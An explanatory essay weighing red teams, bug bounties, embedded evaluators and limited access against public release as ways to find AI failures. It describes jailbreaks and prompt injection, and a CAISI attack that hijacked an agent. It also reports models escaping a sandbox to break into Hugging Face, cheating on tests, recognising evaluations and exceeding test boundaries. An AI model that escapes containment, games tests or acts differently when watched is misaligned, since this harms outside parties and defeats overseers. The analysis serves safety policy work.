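# Whether trusted testers and external red teams can replace public release as a way of finding AI failures

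## How AI failures are found before and after release

AI developers can find a model's failures by giving it to selected people, such as hired testers, security researchers who work for rewards or a handful of partner companies, and fixing the problems they report. They can also open the model to anyone who signs up or pays, and watch for failures in use. Most developers do both, in that order. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each temporarily withheld a new model from the public, and how long to limit access became a question for governments. That June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme under which federal officials may vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

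A failure here means behaviour of an AI system that its developer did not intend and that harms or could harm someone. Safeguards that do not work also count as failures. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, then explain it when the user frames the question as a scene from a novel. This framing is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour instead of one narrow answer.

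Much of the 2026 news about early testers concerns flaws that a model finds in other people's software, which are different from failures of the model itself. For example, according to an AFP report in The Standard, early testers of Google's Gemini 4 Argon used it to find a flaw in hospital software that exposed personal information.

The definition depends on the developer's intentions, which is a weakness. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on 26 interviews and observation at three public testing events, and ask who decides what counts as problematic behaviour. A user may consider a slanted answer a failure while the developer considers it a design choice. In most of the cases that matter here, though, both would agree that something had gone wrong.

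### Five kinds of failure

Some AI failures occur in ordinary use, without any skill or ill will on the user's part. For example, a model might give the wrong dose to someone asking about a medicine, or cite a court case that never took place to a lawyer. A careful reader could spot this kind of error in a single reply.

Short tests seldom reveal harms that build up over weeks. A lonely person may come to depend on a chatbot, or a chatbot may repeatedly agree with a belief that is making its user lose touch with reality. Each reply might pass inspection on its own. The harm comes from the series of replies, which a tester who has the model for an afternoon will not see.

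In deliberate misuse, people want the harmful output, such as working malware, a script for fraud or instructions for a weapon. The failure is in the safeguards, which these users are trying to defeat.

Unauthorised actions by agents are a newer worry. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending requests over a network. It may overstep what its user allowed while pursuing a task, or it may follow a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in a web page or email that makes the agent act against its user's wishes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills and broken into computers belonging to Hugging Face, an AI company. One of the two models was not yet public, as The Standard notes, so a test before release harmed an outside company.

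Rare catastrophes are disasters to which an AI system contributed, such as an epidemic from an engineered pathogen or the collapse of a power grid. They could result from misuse or from an AI agent's actions, so they overlap with those two categories. They need a separate category because nobody can learn about them by waiting for several to happen.

### The channels

Developers have eight main channels for finding failures. The table lists them in order of increasing exposure and describes typical arrangements, though details vary by company and model.

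| Channel | Who takes part | What they can use | For how long | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | The developer's staff and their automated scripts | Any version, with safeguards on or off, plus internal records | Months, before and after release | Whatever the staff have thought of testing |
| Contracted red teams | Specialists from outside firms, research groups or government institutes | An unreleased version, at times with safeguards off | Days to weeks | Agreed topics, such as help with cyberattacks |
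| Bug bounties | Outside researchers, by invitation or open application | The product with its safeguards on | Weeks, or with no end date | Failures that qualify for payment |
| Public contests | Anyone who enters | Models behind the organiser's interface | Hours to weeks | The targets in the contest rules |
| Approved partners | Organisations that the developer or a government has vetted | An early copy, or a version with fewer restrictions | From a day to an open-ended period | Mostly nothing: they do their own work and send feedback |
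| Opt-in previews | Users who ask, often through a waiting list | A nearly finished product | Weeks to months | Nothing in particular |
| A/B tests | A small random share of users, usually unaware of it | The new version in place of the old | Days to weeks | Nothing: the developer compares their reactions with those of other users |
| Broad release | Anyone who signs up or pays | The finished product | As long as the developer offers it | Nothing: the developer watches usage data and reports |

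Further down the table, more people are involved but each has less access. Staff can switch off the safeguards and read the model's reasoning, while members of the public see only the product. People in red teams, bounties and contests are trying to make the model fail. From the approved partners down, nearly everyone is trying to get something else done and finds failures along the way.

The channels overlap in time. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit jailbreaks of a model that the public could already use or was about to get back. Product labels are also an unreliable guide to which channel a launch belongs to. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "free research preview" (Search Engine Journal, *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events*), but it was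 a broad release because anyone could register.

In AI, a red team is a group of people asked to make a system fail by acting as an attacker or a difficult user would. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to American war games during the Cold War, in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Security specialists later applied it to people who attack a computer system at its owner's request.

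The procedure usually has four steps, according to Singh and colleagues. An organiser gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, invites them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyses the results to repair the model and test later ones. In practice, participants mostly type prompts and adapt them to the answers, by hand or with software. Singh and colleagues object that public events of this sort let people judge only systems that already exist and give them no say in the design. Their objection is mainly about power, but it also matters for detection, because many of the choices that produced a failure are hard to undo by the time outsiders arrive.

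Majumdar and colleagues add that most such testing takes place in English and that few employees who serve as red teamers know much about law, ethics or other cultures. They also criticize testers for examining the bare model and neglecting the larger product, in which the model interacts with other software and real users. Even an excellent red team can miss failures outside its members' expertise, and hiring more people with the same background would not help much.

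### Three jobs under one name

"Finding failures" can mean discovering that a type of failure exists, measuring how often it occurs, or checking that a fix works. These tasks require different evidence, and a method that does one well may be useless for another.

A single example is enough to reveal a failure the developer did not know about. One contest entrant can show that a model gives dangerous information when the question is written in verse. The entrant does not need to resemble a typical user. Discovery depends on having varied testers who will try things the staff have not thought of.

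Measuring a failure rate requires knowing how many attempts were made as well as how many failures were found. A bug bounty produces a list of successful attempts, which shouldn't be used to estimate a rate because the hunters' attempts don't represent ordinary use. A/B tests, by contrast, compare two versions on the same traffic at the same time, so they can detect a small change in something the developer already counts. They tend to miss failures that nobody has thought to count.

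Anthropic's sandbox tests show how much a measured failure rate can depend on the test's setting. The company deliberately weakened a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment meant to keep an agent from touching anything outside it, and ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These figures show that the newer model oversteps less in the same scenarios, but they are almost useless for estimating how often a customer's agent will overstep, because customers' tasks seldom require escape.

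Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Outputs from Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, included remarks about possibly being in a test more often than those from any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. It affects measurement most directly, but if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, testers could also miss a type of failure or overestimate how well a fix works.

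Checking a repair requires testing it against the original failure and close variants, and looking for anything else the repair has changed. Majumdar and colleagues say any organisation that runs a red team has a duty to do this, and they call the exercise merely performative if nobody fixes what it finds and confirms that the fixes cause no new problems. After Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

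A few specialists with access to the old and new versions can quickly check a repair. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards for Fable 5. The public can also check a repair by continuing to attack it, but if the repair is bad, the developer finds out at the same time as the attackers.

### From GPT-2 to the restricted models of 2026

OpenAI held back a model as early as February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, watching for misuse between releases. In 2022 it instead opened ChatGPT to the public at launch, and the product reached a million users in five days. Before releasing GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, OpenAI recruited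 more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk to probe early versions before the public knew about the model. That summer the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. For about three years, the usual pattern was some months of private testing followed by release to everyone.

Limited access returned in April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model adept at finding exploitable software flaws, to only a few trusted organisations. Fable 5, a model of the same class, reached the public in June with extra safeguards. On 26 June OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol would at first go only to roughly 20 partners whom the Trump administration had approved, and that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. GPT-6 Astra began on 3 September in what Sweetman and Moneypenny (*GPT-6 Astra*,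 2026) call a limited access programme on Microsoft's cloud service. On 30 September Google gave Gemini 4 Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts.

The waits were short. OpenAI released Sol in July. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that Astra reached Business customers and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plans a day after its limited start. Argon opened to developers and paying subscribers on 13 October, thirteen days after its announcement, though Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that free Gemini users still had no access. Private testing began before these announcements, so testers had more time than these dates show. Still, a day or even a fortnight with outside customers is too short to notice a harm that takes weeks to build.

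Since October, only the model versions with fewer safeguards have stayed restricted. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. It offers Fable to all users and asks organisations to apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Four days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, only to a small group of approved customers in its Daybreak programme. Google's Fairwind programme lets vetted defenders use Argon without its cybersecurity restrictions (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026).

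The phrase "limited access" now covers both a trial period before a model's public release and a lasting restriction on who can use its most dangerous abilities. The trial period is meant to find failures before the public encounters them. The restriction is mainly meant to keep those abilities away from attackers, and anything approved users learn about the model's faults is a secondary benefit.

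### How many testers, how many users

OpenAI said in late September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, up from a billion in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. In early December, it still reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users, including more than 100 million who paid, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report.

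By comparison, about 50 experts tried GPT-4, and about 20 customers were the first to have Sol. The standing programmes are bigger. Google said in October that it was extending Fairwind to hundreds more partners, and *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. If Daybreak had ten thousand participants, ChatGPT would have 120,000 weekly users for each of them.

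Public use can also involve far more hours than testing before release. Anthropic reported more than 1,000 hours of testing against Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use, with safeguards*. If every weekly user of ChatGPT spent one minute with it, they would use it for a total of 20 million hours a week.

These ratios overstate the advantage of release for two reasons. First, a new model is rarely available to all users at once. *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (the-geek.ru, 2026) lists Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu as the plans that included GPT-6.2 Astra when it came out on 17 November, so the 100 million paying customers are the better guide to its early exposure. Second, an hour of attacks by a specialist is far more likely to find a jailbreak than an hour of ordinary use, such as asking for recipes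 or homework help.

The number of people using a system matters more for finding faults that occur at random in ordinary use. If such a fault affected one user in a million each week, it would affect about 1,200 ChatGPT users but probably none of ten thousand testers. OpenAI would still have to hear from some of those users and recognise that they were describing the same fault.

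## The view that only broad release reveals how a model fails

Supporters of broad release point to the number of people who would use a model, and they also argue that the public will use it for purposes no tester would think of. OpenAI has made the second argument since at least 2022. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, it releases models in steps and uses what people do with each one to make the next one safer.

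### OpenAI's case from 2022 to 2026

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outside developers build products on its text generator GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Nearly two years later, OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that deployment had enriched its understanding of safety and misuse "far more than would have been possible through research alone".

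OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but it caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role play of racist fantasies. Some of these uses surprised the company. It had thought of others but underestimated how common they would be, which a longer list of possible misuses would not have corrected.

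OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles. A pilot study of longer answers then suggested that the caps made little difference to how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts that boost misleading material could be the greater danger. It also found that academic tests seldom resembled what customers did. Some tests covered only one narrow topic, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions although customers wanted free text.

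In April 2023, four months after ChatGPT opened to the public, OpenAI made the argument more general. The central claim of *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) is that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. As an example from ordinary use, OpenAI said that answers ChatGPT users had flagged as incorrect became a main source of data for improving GPT-4's accuracy. It rated GPT-4 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the figure does not isolate what the flags contributed.

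OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, gives a theory of why release helps. It argues that if AI were to leap from toy problems to transforming the world, experience with weak systems would teach developers little, and they should treat those systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI says it treated GPT-2 this way. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, in which case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because each system is similar enough to the next for developers to learn from it.

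In a June 2026 statement quoted by NDTV Profit, OpenAI said that no test can stand in for all the ways of setting up a product, all attacks that take several steps, or every "real-world workflow". Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, the company had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a chip for running AI models, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Outside experts also attacked the model by hand. OpenAI's answer to the remaining gap was to reproduce each newly discovered jailbreak, fix it and add it to the tests for later versions.

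However, OpenAI made this statement while announcing a preview for about 20 partners, which it said would help it learn whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. So it expected even a tiny group of real customers to reveal something that its tests had not, which is in some tension with the view that only broad release can do this.

### Support from outside the company

OpenAI earns money from releases, and outsiders have few ways to check what it learned from them. Its 2022 account gave almost no figures beyond "hundreds" of actors. In November 2026 California sued the company, and the state's attorney general accused it of putting growth and rapid development before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's argument may still be right, but the accusation makes independent support for it more valuable.

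The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel comes closest to holding this view in full. In a November 2025 interview, he said he could think of no other engineering discipline where people had made the final product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find. Patel thinks this is because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them.

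His guest was Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, whose new company SSI had planned to build a superintelligence without selling weaker systems on the way. Sutskever said he now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance. This supports the view less than it may appear to, because his main reason was that people, including most AI researchers, cannot imagine powerful AI until they see it, which concerns public understanding more than the discovery of failures. But he also said he could imagine deployment involving a period of trial and error.

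Part of the argument comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who criticise testing on other grounds. In Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, they compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A marketer and a fraudster may ask for the same persuasive email, and someone who tests only the model cannot tell them apart. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, grants many of their points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model. That seems right for instructions on making a nerve agent, which are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a tester can recognise them as a failure without knowing anything about the user.

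People who want better red teaming also point to the limits of testing a model in isolation. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, argues that models bring new threats once they are part of a product, but that deployment also offers new defences, such as detecting and banning malicious users. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to discuss unforeseen problems with technical staff after deployment. Both positions are much weaker than the claim that only broad release reveals how a model fails.

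### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. People use models in ways that nobody lists beforehand.
2. A tester must know what to look for, while users stumble on failures.
3. Many failures appear only with a large number of conversations, a wide variety of them, or a long time.
4. Developers can learn cheaply from small, early releases what they would otherwise learn at great expense from a stronger model.

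If all four hold, testing will always leave failures for the public to reveal, and developers should start learning from the public early.

**Unlisted uses.** This premise is about the variety of conversations, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports it well. But GPT-3 began as a private beta, and OpenAI kept a waiting list for its API until shortly before it published its lessons in March 2022. Most of those lessons therefore came from developers it had admitted, although some of their products may have reached a wider public. The episode is good evidence that an AI company needs outsiders with purposes of their own, but much weaker evidence that access must be open to everyone.

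Once a developer has seen a use, it can test every later model for it, as OpenAI could with medical spam. The premise should therefore weaken as the record of past uses grows, except that people's habits change. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says one lesson was to fully recognize that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier.

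**Knowing what to look for.** This is the weakest of the four. A tester with time and good access can explore without a list of failures to check for, and OpenAI itself now relies on this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They may receive unfinished versions of models, training data, source code and conversations with the staff who did the work. OpenAI expects this access to help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as quoted by ITPro. The assessors have yet to report, so this shows only what OpenAI expects. In an earlier case, though, some expert testers felt that the April 2025 update was slightly off, as OpenAI admits, and the company launched it anyway.

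Users often encounter a failure without noticing it. Someone who is told the wrong dose of a medicine may believe the answer, and a spammer has no reason to report that he got past the safeguards. An analyst at the company then has to find the failure in the records, which requires some idea of what to look for. OpenAI built its early detection systems around the risks it expected, and it was slower to act on misuse for which it had no clear policy. Broad release thus shifts part of the work of finding failures from testers to analysts. It still has one advantage, because analysts can search old records with a new question in mind, whereas a prompt that no tester tried leaves no record to search.

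Supporters of release tend not to distinguish between the number of users, their variety and the time they have to find failures, but each requires a different remedy, as do users' motives.

If a failure occurs at random in a tiny fraction of ordinary replies, the developer needs more conversations to find it. The developer can generate many of them with automated prompts before a public release, provided the prompts resemble what people really ask.

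Running more of the same prompts will not reveal a failure that arises only in an unusual language, job or combination of software. The developer needs to test with different people and products. OpenAI's 2022 *Best practices for deploying language models* recommends teams with diverse backgrounds for this reason. An opt-in preview can also add variety, though it reaches only people who volunteer.

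Harms that build up slowly appear only when the same people use a model for a long time. A three-month trial with a few hundred volunteers could reveal a growing dependence on a chatbot that a single day of use by a billion people would not. Testers can look for these harms by running longer trials, and the only advantage of broad release here is that it does not end.

Motive is the hardest of these to reproduce. A hired tester wants a finding to report, while a seller of fake cures wants customers and will keep adapting until he has usable advertisements or gives up. Developers can pay people to imitate criminals, but any sensible process for approving early users keeps actual criminals out. For Sol, OpenAI described reviewing conversations across an account to separate persistent malicious behaviour from legitimate security work. A developer can test such a system on invented accounts,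 but needs real offenders' activity to learn how they behave. Broad release is therefore hardest to replace for finding deliberate misuse, which is also where a failed safeguard can do the most damage to people who never used the product.

**Learning while the stakes are low.** This premise depends on whether future models will fail in the ways that today's do, not on the number, variety or motives of users. Jailbreaks seem to carry over to some extent, since otherwise there would be little point in testing new models with old jailbreaks. But OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It has since become more cautious. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any of the most advanced training runs. Ideally this documentation would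 amount to a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence about the risks. OpenAI says such a case is hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence against the premise. By July 2026 OpenAI had six years of experience with outside customers, yet its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) credits the break-in itself with showing why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. One case cannot settle the matter, since nobody can count the accidents that earlier lessons prevented.

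Patel's comparison with aircraft has a similar limit. Investigators can usually establish why an aircraft crashed, and the direct damage ends with the crash. Manufacturers must also satisfy a regulator before an aircraft carries passengers, so aviation is a good precedent for learning from use after strict testing, but not in place of it.

### What supporters concede

OpenAI tests for the most serious known risks before public release. It spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and said then that later systems might need longer. Before previewing Sol, it checked whether the model reached "Critical", the level of hacking ability at which OpenAI's rules require the strongest precautions. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the conditions tested.

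GPT-6 Astra did reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards but held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. By November 2026, OpenAI required one safety review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release to customers. In 2025, it had said that it might restrict some future models to trusted users, or release only the tools that an AI had developed.

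OpenAI therefore acts on a more moderate view than its slogans suggest, which is that a developer should rule out the catastrophes it can foresee before release and learn about other failures from use. But a developer can only test for a catastrophe that someone has thought of, and the case for release starts from the claim that people cannot think of everything. Supporters can only hope that a weaker model will first produce a smaller version of any disaster that nobody has foreseen.

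### Who pays for the lesson

The main objection is that the developer learns from failures that harm users and people who never chose to use the product, such as anyone who received the medical spam. Supporters reply that gradual release limits the harm from each failure. In 2022 OpenAI described learning as much as it could "at small scale" before larger launches, and a year later it described releasing systems to "a steadily broadening group of people".

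Arithmetic supports the reply for common failures. If a fault harms one user in a thousand, a release to 10,000 people would harm about ten of them. If the developer then noticed and fixed the fault, it would spare the million people whom a launch to a billion would have harmed. But if a fault harms one user in ten million, the first 10,000 people would almost certainly not reveal it, and about a hundred people would be harmed once a billion had access. Stages as short as Astra's limited start also miss harms that take longer to appear.

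The reply creates a problem for its supporters, because a developer could select ten thousand people or admit them from a waiting list. If the early stages reveal the common failures without too much harm, that is a good argument for having early stages, but not for opening them to everyone.

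## The view that well-chosen testers can find most failures first

People who favour limited access think that who tests a model matters much more than how many people use it. They expect a small number of skilled testers, with better access than any customer has, to find most failures before the public gets the model.

### Skill, access and a head start

Most conversations with a chatbot resemble many others, so the developer learns very little from each new one. A specialist tries things that no customer has asked for, notices when an answer looks slightly wrong and follows it up. The case for specialists is strongest for failures that need several unlikely steps in a row, because ordinary users would almost never take all of them by accident.

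In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let a real attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. People using the agent for everyday tasks would have been very unlikely to find this attack.

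The CAISI case is better evidence that testers' skill matters than that testers can find failures before release. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the product worked, but it attacked the version OpenAI had already released.

Chosen testers can also examine things the public never sees. OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) model versions with some safeguards removed, along with internal policies and the reasoning of its monitoring models, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. AISI's work produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. A user blocked by one safeguard never reaches the next, but a tester who can switch off the first can check whether the second works by itself.

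Public release cannot test some safeguards, because customers never touch them. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside their own companies. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's system, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with someone from Redwood Research. METR reports finding new vulnerabilities in both.

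Anthropic makes a related argument for long simulations of high-stakes situations, which it expects to catch behaviour that is less likely to appear in ordinary tests with real users. VentureBeat reported this after Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models.

Limited access can also give the developer time to fix a failure before attackers learn of it. A tester can report a jailbreak privately, whereas a member of the public may post it online. OpenAI patched the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day of CAISI's reports. But this advantage lasts only until somebody else finds the same flaw, and it is most useful when the public does not yet have the model.

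### More testers, more independence or more legal protection

Google and Anthropic both acted on this view in 2026. According to The Standard, Google held back Gemini 4 Argon and planned to collect testers' feedback before a wider release; its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended its restricted Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in June. Both companies were adding testers but still controlled who took part.

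Shayne Longpre and co-authors propose in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that developers accept standardised reports of many kinds of flaw from outside researchers, and promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith. They also propose a way to pass each report on to other companies whose models may share the flaw. Most independent researchers can reach only released products, so these measures would do more to make broad release safer than to replace it.

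Others care most about independence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for outside auditors to check developers' safety claims using confidential information. They set out four levels of assurance, from audits over a fixed period to continuous checks that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. Their contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know this work well but have a conflict of interest, since their organizations could get more of it if the proposal were adopted.

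In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than other developers by committing the company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. He cited banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He also promised that the evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

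Six days later, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it or make its payment depend on its findings. On the same day, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, but said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

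Next, on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. OpenAI, whose chief executive had promised to match Amodei's commitment, signed the agreements with its four assessors a month later. By then Amodei (2026) had proposed, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that future legislation include embedded evaluators.

The two companies offer quite different terms. The table compares three of the arrangements. Its details come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and the agreements quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

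| Arrangement | People and time | What they can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with an open-ended commitment | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, privileged legal exchanges and, usually, model architecture | Their own conclusions, without approval; Anthropic can redact only narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
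| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Evidence on four agreed claims, for agreed models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training, and selected models | Findings, but not results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |

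METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better, but without customer data the team cannot learn what a broad release would have shown about how the public ordinarily uses a model.

### Whether testers get what they need

Chosen testers need enough time and access to find most failures first. They must also differ from one another and be free to publish, and the developer must act on their reports. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

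In 2025, METR said it had only limited time to test OpenAI's o3 model, and the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week for safety checks before a major release, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. METR still found that o3 had a "high propensity" to cheat on tests to raise its score, so a short test can be enough to find a common failure.

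Some engagements are now much longer. METR had about 11 weeks to study Anthropic's internal data for a report on the pace of the company's research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But longer access to a company does not guarantee more days with each new model before its launch. METR's team of six may also be too small to use the time well. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents.

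**Access** for outside testers has improved, though developers still choose whether to grant it. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR test internal models and read their reasoning. But in September 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

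Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI staff's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks conversations with employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

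Giving testers deep access also carries risks. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so these tests need strong containment.

**Variety** among testers looks weakest. METR, Apollo and Transluce recur in most of these arrangements, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has cautioned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. OpenAI says that its first assessments concentrate on alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended, and on safeguards during training and internal use. That focus is sensible for failures that the public could never find, but it does little for patients who get the wrong dose or lonely people who come to depend on a chatbot. Doctors,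 teachers and people who use models in languages other than English would probably add more there than another alignment researcher.

An evaluator's freedom to publish depends on its contract. In October 2025, a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its account of a review to OpenAI for approval. Anthropic now has three tiers of outside evaluator, and those in the lowest, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need its permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators still publish criticism, as METR did in May 2026 when it concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

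Redaction can still hide the evidence. Before METR published its study of Anthropic's research pace in November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other companies go faster. The study measured speed rather than failures, and it began before the embedded-evaluator commitment and was separate from it. If a developer fixes a fault without disclosing it, other developers may leave the same fault in their own models, and the public cannot tell whether the fix worked.

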